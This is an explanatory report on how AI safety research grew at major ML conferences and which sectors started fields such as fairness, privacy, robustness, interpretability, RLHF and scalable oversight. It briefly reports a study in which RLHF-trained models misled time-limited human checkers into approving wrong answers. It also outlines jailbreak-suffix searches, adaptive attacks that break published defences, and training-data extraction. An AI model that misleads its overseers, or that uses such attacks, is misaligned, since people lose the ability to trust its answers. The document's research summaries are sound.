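The longest series comes from *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, which tracks papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It sorts papers into four classes and counts only the class for frontier systems and misalignment as safety. A paper that tests a hiring model for racial bias would normally go under ethics and fairness, and one that explains a loan decision to the applicant would go under explainable AI. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified the papers using only their titles and abstracts. It also assigned each safety paper one of 17 subjects and scored how central safety was to it on a seven-point scale.

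The older datasets combine explainability with mechanistic interpretability. The tracker has a separate class for explainable AI, so most of its interpretability papers should be closer to the mechanistic kind. The tracker's creators admit that the boundaries between the classes are fuzzy. They published the language model's reasoning for every paper, but their write-up gives no error rate.

### How fast did safety research grow?

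| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers at the conferences grew about 29-fold from 2020 to 2025. The growth of the conferences explains only a small part of this increase, because they accepted 3.3 times as many papers overall in 2025 as in 2020.

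The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, which is scheduled for December in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS, 2026). The conference has already chosen its papers, including more than 90 by Mila researchers (Mila, 2026). Its main track accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). If it accepted as many in 2026 and 8.3% were about safety, the year's total would rise from 999 to about 1,440. The share of safety papers would probably change much less, since it has been similar at the three conferences.

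A second count found almost the same growth. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Its sample adds AAAI, three language-processing conferences and the three responsible AI conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5%) to 1,282 (6.4%) over that period. As in the tracker, the share jumped from 1.5% in 2023 to about 4% in 2024.

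The two studies used closely related DeepSeek models and similar definitions of safety, so they may share some mistakes. But Silva and Oduro also ran samples through a model from another family. It agreed with their DeepSeek model 98% of the time on whether a paper was a candidate for safety or ethics, and 85% of the time on whether that concern was one of the paper's main goals or only a side note.

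### The 17 subjects

The table gives the tracker's totals for all years, with a short description of what research on each subject tries to do.

| Subject | Aim of the research | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out how a model computes its outputs | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as people intend | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | Keep behaviour reliable on hostile inputs | 298 | 12.8% |
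| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find its weaknesses | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | Block harmful requests and outputs | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise AI on tasks people cannot easily judge | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test for abilities that could cause great harm | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | Watch a running model for signs of bad behaviour | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting | 45 | 1.9% |
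| Scheming and deception | Study models that mislead people or hide their goals | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations | Develop a theory of how goal-directed systems behave | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | Study rules and institutions for AI | 26 | 1.1% |
| Control | Limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned | 9 | 0.4% |
| Strategy and forecasting | Predict AI progress and plan for it | 8 | 0.3% |
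| Model organisms | Create misaligned models on purpose to study them | 5 | 0.2% |
| Biorisk | Keep AI from helping people make biological weapons | 3 | 0.1% |
| AI welfare | Ask whether AI systems have interests that matter morally | 2 | 0.1% |

About 91% of these papers date from 2024 or later, so the totals mostly reflect the last three years, and they include only papers that the three conferences accepted. The forum post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 safety papers. Its creator started with about 350 papers, collected everything that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's model Claude keep those clearly about safety. That method favours subjects close to the original 350, but the size of the database suggests that the tracker misses a lot of research.

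The tracker has no separate category for RLHF. Most safety papers on RLHF probably fall under alignment training, while a paper that uses it only to make a model more useful could fall under general capabilities. The tracker does separate alignment training from scalable oversight, which Delaney and colleagues combined.

The order of the subjects depends partly on how a classifier separates them. The tracker counts 298 papers on adversarial robustness and 286 on red-teaming, while Silva and Oduro count 127 and 422. In both studies, the two subjects together make up 25% of safety papers. A paper that presents a new way to trick a chatbot could reasonably go under either heading, so the rank of adversarial robustness by itself means little. Both studies place interpretability well ahead of alignment training, and alignment training well ahead of scalable oversight.

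### Which subject was largest in 2020?

In the tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest safety subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring, and research on scheming and deception grew from almost no papers. Robustness was also the largest subject in CSET's clusters from around 2020. But the tracker has only 105 safety papers from 2020 to 2022, spread over 17 subjects, so labeling a few papers differently could change the ranking of subjects.

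Silva and Oduro found nearly the opposite. In their data, interpretability and monitoring together fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, as researchers turned toward attacking and constraining language models.

The disagreement has at least two likely causes. Silva and Oduro include language-processing conferences, where many researchers were already studying what language models had learned. They also put the robustness of narrow systems, such as image classifiers, in a separate reliability class. The tracker has a reliability class too, but it may classify more of these papers as safety. It counts more than twice as many papers on adversarial robustness as Silva and Oduro do, even though it covers fewer conferences.

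The early ranking covers only part of robustness research, because both studies classify much of that research as reliability rather than safety. If academia leans toward robustness, many of its robustness papers may be classified as reliability.

The number of interpretability papers grew roughly 22-fold between 2020 and 2025, from 19 of 34 safety papers to about 417 of 1,282. Their share still fell from 55.9% to 32.5%, because the rest of safety research grew even faster.

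The trend reverses if the total also includes Silva and Oduro's ethics papers, which count as safety in the broad sense of the term. Interpretability and monitoring then rise from about 5% of the total in 2020 to about 17% in 2025.

### Did fairness, privacy and explainability decline?

Stanford HAI has yearly counts for fairness, which the tracker's write-up lacks, at six conferences (AAAI, AIES, FAccT, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). It searched for conference papers containing responsible AI keywords. The figures below for 2020 to 2024 come from its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), and those for 2025 come from the next edition.

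| Year | Fairness and bias | Privacy and data governance | Transparency and explainability | Security and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 98 | 124 | 134 | 168 |
| 2021 | 150 | 150 | 189 | 215 |
| 2022 | 169 | 92 | 231 | 285 |
| 2023 | 212 | 213 | 393 | 276 |
| 2024 | 408 | 186 | 355 | 521 |
| 2025 | 462 | 248 | 405 | 641 |
| Growth, 2020–2025 | 4.7-fold | 2.0-fold | 3.0-fold | 3.8-fold |

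By Silva and Oduro's count, the same six conferences accepted about 2.9 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. Fairness's share of those papers rose, explainability's stayed roughly the same, and privacy's fell even though the number of privacy papers doubled.

Some subjects lost share even though their number of papers grew. From 2024 to 2025, the number of fairness papers rose by 13%, but fairness fell from 27.8% to 26.3% of the total for the four subjects. (That total counts some papers more than once, since a paper can belong to several subjects.) Explainability also grew in number and lost share.

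The year before, two subjects shrank. Explainability fell from 393 papers to 355 and privacy from 213 to 186, though both recovered in 2025. The privacy count varies so much from year to year that a single fall is weak evidence of a trend. Stanford HAI also warns that the count probably underestimates privacy research, because some of it appears at specialised conferences that the count leaves out.

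Fairness grew faster than security and safety in Stanford HAI's data, while Silva and Oduro found a 38-fold rise in safety papers. The results probably differ because Stanford HAI's category is much broader. It already had 168 papers in 2020, compared with 34 safety papers in Silva and Oduro's larger set of conferences. Older security research may account for much of the difference.

Silva and Oduro's figures for fairness are close to Stanford HAI's. They counted 318 ethics papers in 2020 and 1,213 in 2025. Fairness stayed near 40% of these, which implies roughly 130 fairness papers in 2020 and nearly 500 in 2025. But over the same period, fairness fell from over a third to about a fifth of all the safety and ethics papers they counted.

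#### Did safety research take over the subject of fairness?

Silva and Oduro found little sign that fairness research had moved into safety under another name. About 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in the abstract, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and the safety figure hardly changed as the field grew. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities. Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety can't protect everyone while it ignores racism against Black people.

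Part of this result comes from Silva and Oduro's definitions, which assign social bias in language models to ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a frontier safety problem. To address this, they checked the wording of abstracts separately from the class labels. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the racial harm using safety vocabulary. The divide between the two fields therefore isn't just a product of the classifier, although the check covered only race, not fairness in general.

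Fairness research may be changing too. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) reviews six years of papers from TrustNLP, a workshop on trustworthy language processing. It describes early papers that measured bias and later ones that studied how fairness conflicts with explainability or performance. A classifier that allows one label per paper could put some of the later work under another subject. The workshop is small, though, with only 30 fairness papers in six years.

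### Who wrote the safety papers?

The tracker's creators searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for the names of selected safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. They looked at the first page and the acknowledgments, and a language model checked each match. About 600 papers had a confirmed link to a name on the list. The tracker doesn't divide papers into academia and industry.

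Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers and led 42 of them. Whether the other 65 count as industry papers depends on the counting rule. OpenAI appeared on 74 papers and Anthropic on 51.

The three frontier labs would have taken part in 232 safety papers, or about 10% of the total, if no paper involved more than one of them. Shared papers would lower that figure, and missed affiliations would raise it. The figure covers only these three labs, so it doesn't measure industry's share.

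Fellowship papers are also hard to count because a single paper may involve a fellowship, a university and a company. A commenter on *What holds AI safety together?*, a forum post about a study of co-authorship, said that fellowships borrow mentors from other institutions and that MATS had contributed to about 185 papers. The tracker credits MATS with 48, partly because it covers only three conferences and lists one lead organisation per paper.

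#### Papers with no tracked organisation

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a tracked organisation or funder behind them. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available text did. The number grew 30-fold, but the share fell from 56% to 16%.

Nine papers are too few for a reliable percentage, so a better comparison uses all the years before 2026. A third of the papers from those years (about 450 of roughly 1,350) had a tracked link. A fall from a third to less than a sixth is fairly large, though the tracker's write-up calls it slight. The tracker's creators estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, which is far too few to explain the fall.

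Many of the other 804 papers from 2026 probably came from academia, but "untracked" means only that no name on the list turned up. A safety paper from an independent researcher, or from a start-up or a bank's research team whose company wasn't on the list, would also be untracked.

The tracked group also includes much academic work, such as Mila's 46 papers. A university team counts as tracked if it thanks a listed funder, and 120 papers credit Open Philanthropy, a large funder of safety research. The growth in untracked papers shows that safety research spread well beyond its usual organisations and funders, but it doesn't show that academia grew faster than industry.

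### Two causes of a changing total

A subject's share of all safety papers can rise because researchers in academia, industry or both devote more of their work to it. It can also rise without anyone changing subject, if the sector that already favours it grows faster than the other.

If every paper belongs to one of the two sectors, then:

subject's total share = (industry's share of all safety papers × subject's share within industry) + (academia's share of all safety papers × subject's share within academia)

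The change between two years is the sum of two effects:

- **Mix effect** = (industry's average share of all safety papers × change in the subject's share within industry) + (academia's average share of all safety papers × change in the subject's share within academia)
- **Growth effect** = change in industry's share of all safety papers × (subject's average share within industry − subject's average share within academia)

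Each average is halfway between the values for the first and last years.

This example uses invented numbers. In the first year, academia publishes 80 safety papers and industry publishes 20. The table shows two possible outcomes for the last year.

| | Academic papers on interpretability | Industry papers on interpretability | Total share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 8 of 80 (10%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 18% |
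| Last year, if industry grows faster | 60 of 600 (10%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 26% |
| Last year, if academia changes its mix | 160 of 800 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 26% |

Interpretability's total share rises by eight percentage points in both cases, so a reader couldn't tell them apart from the totals alone. In the first, industry's share of all safety papers goes from 20% to 40%. Industry devotes 50% of its safety papers to interpretability and academia devotes 10%, so the growth effect is 20 points × (50% − 10%) = 8 points. In the second, academia doubles its interpretability share from 10% to 20%. Academia publishes 80% of all safety papers, so the mix effect is 80% × 10 points = 8 points.

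The published totals show that safety research grew and that its mix of subjects changed, although the two studies disagree about how the mix changed in the early years. The totals leave the same uncertainty because they don't give each subject's share within each sector for two different years, which is needed to measure both effects. Interpretability's rise to first place in the tracker is therefore not evidence that either companies or universities turned toward it.

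The overall mix could also change simply because the share of papers from each country changed, since American and Chinese researchers may favour different subjects. At the six conferences it covers, Stanford HAI counts 788 American and 322 Chinese papers on responsible AI in 2024, but 394 American and 812 Chinese papers in 2025. Some of this shift may come from changes in the data, though, because the previous edition gave 669 American and 268 Chinese papers for the same 2024 conferences.

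We can estimate how much the growth of untracked papers might matter. Tracked organisations' share of safety papers fell by about 17 points, from a third to 16%. Suppose interpretability made up 50% of their safety papers and 20% of everyone else's. The growth in untracked papers would then lower interpretability's total share by 17 points × 30%, or about five points. Silva and Oduro found a fall of 23 points. The two studies cover different conferences and years, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that at least some researchers changed what they worked on.

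Researchers could separate the two effects by adding every author's affiliation to the tracker's public data. The results would be most useful from about 2024 onward. Only 26 safety papers appeared in 2020, so dividing them by sector and subject would leave most categories with one paper or none.

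## Does each subject belong to the sector it is usually credited to?

The usual credits are about half right if a subject belongs to the sector that started it. Fairness research began at universities and scalable oversight began at what are now the frontier labs, as usually credited. But company researchers helped to found privacy and robustness research, which people usually credit to academia, and university researchers were training software on people's judgments years before OpenAI and DeepMind tried it. It is harder to say which sector publishes most on a subject or specialises in it, because the publication counts cover some of the six subjects badly and omit others.

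### Fairness

The first papers on discrimination by machine learning systems came from European universities. In *Discrimination-aware Data Mining* (2008), Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini of the University of Pisa searched records of past decisions for patterns that disadvantage a protected group. Such patterns can be indirect. For example, a bank that rarely lends to people in one postcode may be turning away an ethnic minority even if it never records anyone's ethnicity. Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy of Eindhoven University of Technology worked on preventing discrimination. In 2010 they built decision trees with constraints against it and tested them on income data and the Dutch censuses of 1971 and 2001, according to the list of early work in *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (2016).

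Companies joined within a few years. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2012), one of the best-known early papers on the theory, had two authors at Microsoft, one at IBM and two at the University of Toronto. It requires a system to treat similar people similarly:

difference between two people's chances of an outcome ≤ distance between the two people

If two loan applicants are 0.05 apart on an agreed measure of creditworthiness, their chances of getting a loan may differ by at most five percentage points, though agreeing on the measure is the hard part.

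Another standard definition of fairness, from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), also has authors from both sectors, one at Google and two in academia. It requires only that people who deserve a good outcome get it equally often in every group. If a bank approves 80% of the white applicants who would repay, it must approve 80% of the Black applicants who would repay.

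Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 paper on bias in commercial face analysis came from the MIT Media Lab and Microsoft Research. One of the three products they tested was Microsoft's. The worst product misclassified the sex of 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while no product misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

Microsoft and Google both set up research groups on fairness and related subjects. Google's group lost its two leaders, Gebru in 2020 and Mitchell in 2021, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models.

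Academia seems to publish most of the work. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) sorted 95 studies by their authors' affiliations. Universities and research centres wrote 82 alone and the other 13 with companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 papers on how companies practise responsible AI. About 87% had an academic author and about 20% had an industry one, although company researchers might seem to have an advantage on this subject. Both reviews cover small parts of the field, but their results agree with the broader counts of responsible AI papers.

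Both sectors still work on fairness. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford, argues that most tests reward a language model for treating every group identically, even where the law or the facts call for a distinction. Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions to check whether models can tell when to treat groups differently and when not to. At OpenAI, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues studied fairness to the person using the chatbot in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024). They compared ChatGPT's replies to the same request from users with different names and found that fewer than 1% of the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. The OpenAI team could draw on real conversations with ChatGPT, which the Stanford researchers could not.

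### Privacy

Privacy has a weaker claim to be an academic subject, because its central idea came from a paper with two authors at Microsoft. In *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), Dwork and McSherry of Microsoft, Nissim of Ben-Gurion University and Smith of the Weizmann Institute laid the basis for what researchers now call differential privacy. A calculation on a database is differentially private if adding or removing any one person's record barely changes the chance of any result:

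probability of a result with the record ≤ e^ε × probability of the same result without it

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely. Researchers provide this guarantee by adding random noise to the answer, and they add more when a single record could change the answer more.

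Ten years later, a team at Google developed a practical way to train neural networks under the same guarantee, in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, Chu and colleagues, 2016). Training normally adjusts a network slightly after each batch of examples. Their method limits how much each example can contribute to the adjustment and then adds noise to the total, so the trained network reveals little about any one example.

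University researchers did more of the early work on attacks. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2017), written mostly by Cornell researchers, showed that an outsider can often tell whether a record was in a model's training data. Later attacks involved both sectors. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) had authors at Google, OpenAI, Apple and four American universities. They got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training text word for word, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.

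Google continued this work in 2025 with VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Google says the model is about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier, so the privacy guarantee still reduces performance a great deal. Staab, Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich studied a leak that differential privacy does not stop, in which a language model guesses where a writer lives or how old she is from small hints in her text. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2025), they had one model make such guesses and another rewrite the text until the guesses failed.

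### Robustness

Robustness research on neural networks grew out of two papers with many Google authors. Toner and Acharya found that these were the most-cited papers in their robustness clusters. The first, *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2014), showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify an image completely, such as by labeling a school bus or a fluffy white dog as an ostrich.

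The paper also shows how hard it is to assign a founding paper to a sector. Three of its seven authors worked at Google, two at New York University and one at the University of Montreal, while the seventh listed both New York University and Facebook. Fractional counting gives industry 43% or 57% of the paper, depending on the affiliation used for the seventh author. First-author counting gives industry all of it, since Szegedy worked at Google.

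The second paper, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015), had three authors, all at Google, and gave a quick method for such attacks. An attacker works out whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would increase the network's error, then changes every pixel by the same tiny amount in the direction that increases it.

But the basic problem was older. Spammers and malware writers had long tried to evade filters that learn from examples, and academic security researchers had studied these attempts. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues, mostly at the University of Cagliari, fooled several kinds of classifier, including a detector of malicious PDF files. Readers who consider robustness a branch of computer security would credit academia with starting it.

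Universities certainly took it up. Toner and Acharya's robustness clusters contain almost no papers from before 2014, but the number rose slowly from about 2015 and much faster from about 2017. That year Madry, Makelov and colleagues at MIT wrote *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which turned the defence into a two-part problem:

choose the network that minimises [the average, over training examples, of the largest error that an allowed change can cause]

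The training program searches for the most damaging small change to each example and then trains the network on the changed example. Many later defences build on this method.

By 2025 much robustness research concerned chatbots. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. In automated tests, they cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safety training from 86% to 4.4%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere, describes attacks that broke 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, by adapting to each defence. With companies involved in papers like these, it makes little sense to credit robustness to academia alone, although no count shows how many of the thousands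 of less famous papers come from universities.

### Interpretability

Explainability and mechanistic interpretability have different histories. Two of the most widely used explanation methods, LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) and SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), came from the University of Washington. LIME explains a single decision by making many slightly altered copies of the input, recording how the model's answer changes, and fitting a simple formula to the results. If a model rejects a loan application, LIME might show that the applicant's short credit history counted most against her. Companies soon contributed their own methods, such as Google's integrated gradients (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017).

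Mechanistic interpretability also has academic precursors. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), by Zeiler and Fergus of New York University, is the most-cited paper in Toner and Acharya's interpretability clusters, with more than twice as many citations as the next. It showed which parts of an image activate particular units deep inside a network. But the research programme now called "mechanistic" took shape at frontier labs. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI argued that researchers could trace how units combine into "circuits". In one image network, they found a unit that detected cars by drawing on units for windows near the top of an image and wheels near the bottom. Olah and others then left to found Anthropic, which published a similar analysis of small language models in 2021.

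Researchers outside the large companies soon contributed central methods. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers use sparse autoencoders, small networks that split the model's activity into many features with clearer meanings. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023, weeks before Anthropic's better-known paper on the same method. They were affiliated with the University of Bristol and three organisations from the third group of safety researchers, including the MATS fellowship.

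*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a forum post on the field's history, searched arXiv for terms such as "sparse autoencoders" and "probing" and found about 34 papers from 2020 and 657 from 2025. The three largest frontier labs can have written only a small part of the 2025 total, since Delaney and colleagues found 19 mechanistic papers from them in more than two and a half years. Even if that list missed half and the labs then published five times as fast, they would have written about 75 papers in 2025, or 11% of the total. Universities, nonprofits and other companies wrote the rest, in unknown proportions. The post describes a wave of small interpretability organisations that includes both start-ups, such as Goodfire, and nonprofits, such as Transluce.

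The frontier labs still have one clear advantage in that they can look inside their own commercial models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company was selling at the time. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento".

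University teams do similar work on smaller models. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025), led from Northeastern University, found features for gender inside a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies. Removing those features made the classifier rely less on gender.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Academic researchers had the idea of training machines on people's judgments well before the frontier labs did. Toner and Acharya's reward learning clusters include two early papers on working out a goal from someone's behaviour, one by Ng and Russell at Berkeley (2000) and one by Abbeel and Ng at Stanford (2004). In 2009, Knox and Stone at the University of Texas at Austin had people train a program to play Tetris by signalling approval or disapproval as it played. Two years later, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, at public research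 institutions in France, had an expert rank a robot's attempts at a task, which is close to how RLHF works now.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), by authors from OpenAI and DeepMind, made the idea work with large neural networks. A person watched two short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict those choices, and the robot practised to get high scores from it. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour. Nobody had to write a formula for a good backflip, which would have been hard.

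OpenAI's researchers then applied the method to language. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

#### A simpler method from Stanford

An important later advance came from a university. RLHF as OpenAI practised it needed a separate reward model and a long, unstable phase of trial and error. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) at Stanford, showed how to do without both.

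They started from the usual goal, which is a model that earns high reward without moving too far from its starting version. Mathematically, the ideal model for that goal satisfies:

new probability of a reply = starting probability × e^(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Here β sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting version, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all replies to the prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

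reward = β × ln(new probability ÷ starting probability) + β × ln Z

Z is impractical to calculate, since it involves every possible reply. But RLHF assumes that a person's choice between two replies depends only on the difference between their rewards, and Z is the same for both replies, so it cancels. The chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is then:

σ(β × [ln(new probability of A ÷ starting probability of A) − ln(new probability of B ÷ starting probability of B)])

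The function σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−t) turns any number into a probability. The language model itself can now supply everything in the formula, so the researchers can train it directly to predict people's choices.

Suppose β is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B. The difference in the square brackets is ln 2 − ln ½ = 1.39, half of that is 0.69, and σ(0.69) is about 67%. If people chose A, training keeps adjusting the model to raise this figure.

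GPT-4 preferred a DPO model's summaries to reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained with ordinary RLHF. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), a team based mainly at Tsinghua University, later found that carefully tuned RLHF did better than DPO on several tasks. Companies adopted DPO anyway, including Meta for its Llama 3 models.

The exchange also went the other way. Stanford's team tested DPO on preference data that OpenAI and Anthropic had collected and released.

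*A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 25 RLHF papers on arXiv in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. The post argues that RLHF grew so fast because it had become a standard part of machine learning and was no longer mainly a safety topic. The labs that made it famous can have written only a small part of that total, since Delaney and colleagues' count averages about 12 papers a year from them on human feedback of all kinds.

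Recent papers also come from both sectors. Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released more than 40,000 human preference judgments. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) has a first author at Tsinghua and co-authors at Anthropic and several American universities. It found that people with limited time to check a model's answers approved wrong ones more often after the model was trained with RLHF, although the model had not become any better at the tasks.

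### Scalable oversight

Frontier labs have a stronger claim to scalable oversight than to any other subject. The term comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which had three authors at Google, one at OpenAI, one at Stanford and one at Berkeley. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei at OpenAI proposed debate in *AI Safety via Debate*.

"AI safety via debate" tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two debaters who saw the whole image, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a program that could see only six pixels. The judge's accuracy was 59.4% with random pixels and 88.9% with pixels the debaters chose. The experiment used no language and no human judges, so it was weak evidence about how well people would judge debates.

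OpenAI, where debate originated, was a nonprofit until 2019, so strictly speaking the method came from neither academia nor industry. It would count as academic under a rule that treats every institution except a company that way.

Another approach, weak-to-strong generalisation, came from OpenAI after it had become a company. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained a strong model on the answers of a weaker one, mistakes included, with the weak model standing in for human supervisors. They measured how much of the gap between the two models the training closed:

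performance gap recovered = (student's score − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's best score − weak model's score)

The best score is what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60%, the best score is 90%, and the strong model scores 75% when trained on the weak model's answers, then it has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap, or nearly 80% of it with a change to the training method. The approach worked poorly on data from ChatGPT's reward models.

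University researchers took up both approaches. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), mostly from New York University, had people debate questions about stories the judge had not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after talking to a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), with a first author at University College London and co-authors at Anthropic, found a similar benefit when language models did the debating. In 2024, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, of MIT and Northwestern University, worked out mathematical conditions under which a student model can correct its teacher's mistakes.

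OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years, but disbanded the team in May 2024 after its two leaders left. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* calls this the loss of scalable oversight's main institutional backer.

Other institutions continued the research. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), from MIT, treats oversight as a contest between a weaker supervisor and a stronger model. When the model was rated 400 points higher on the scale used in chess, the supervisor won about 52% of the time in debate but only about 10% when it had to spot a deliberate flaw in code. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), from Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, deals with dishonest debaters who hide an error in an argument too complicated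 for anyone to check.

### What downloadable models changed

Training a large language model costs far more than most university groups can pay. Much academic work on interpretability and RLHF became possible because companies and nonprofits publicly released the weights of models they had trained. Examples include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen, and the nonprofit EleutherAI's Pythia.

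A researcher who can use a model only through a company's website sees the text it produces, and sometimes the probabilities of a few words. With the weights, she can run the model on her own computers, record every intermediate calculation, change any of them and train the model further. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* identified eight broad ways researchers use AI models. Five require the weights, two mostly depend on them, and one does not need them.

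#### Studying a model's internals

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion, describes experiments that required access to a model's weights and could not have been run through a chat window. The team wanted to know where a model stores a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They first recorded the model's internal activity during a normal run. They then ran it again with noise added to the words "Space Needle", so that it no longer answered "Seattle", and restored the recorded activity one piece at a time to see which pieces brought the right answer back. The most important ones were in the middle layers, at the last word of the name. The team used GPT-2 XL, from OpenAI, and GPT-J, from EleutherAI.

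EleutherAI saved 154 copies of each Pythia model at successive points in its training and released them with the training data, so researchers can see how an ability develops. Google DeepMind went further in 2024 with Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, so other researchers did not have to train their own.

Delaney and colleagues suggest that academia may be especially well suited to mechanistic interpretability, because improving the techniques doesn't require the largest models and the results make good papers. If so, people credit industry with a subject that downloadable models have made unusually easy for universities to study.

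Access to weights also helps researchers who attack models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues, a team led from Carnegie Mellon, searched for strings of odd characters that make a chatbot answer harmful requests. The search required the internal calculations of downloadable models. The resulting strings often worked on GPT-3.5, whose weights the team had never seen, but rarely on Anthropic's Claude 2.

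#### Training on preferences without a large budget

Further training used to be expensive even with free weights, because a computer has to hold much more than the model in memory during training. Two methods, one from each sector, reduced the memory required. LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2021, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. QLoRA, which Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues at the University of Washington published in 2023, does the same but also stores the original weights in 4 bits each instead of 16. Together, the two methods cut the memory needed to train a model with 65 billion parameters from more than 780 gigabytes to less than 48, which fits on a single graphics processor.

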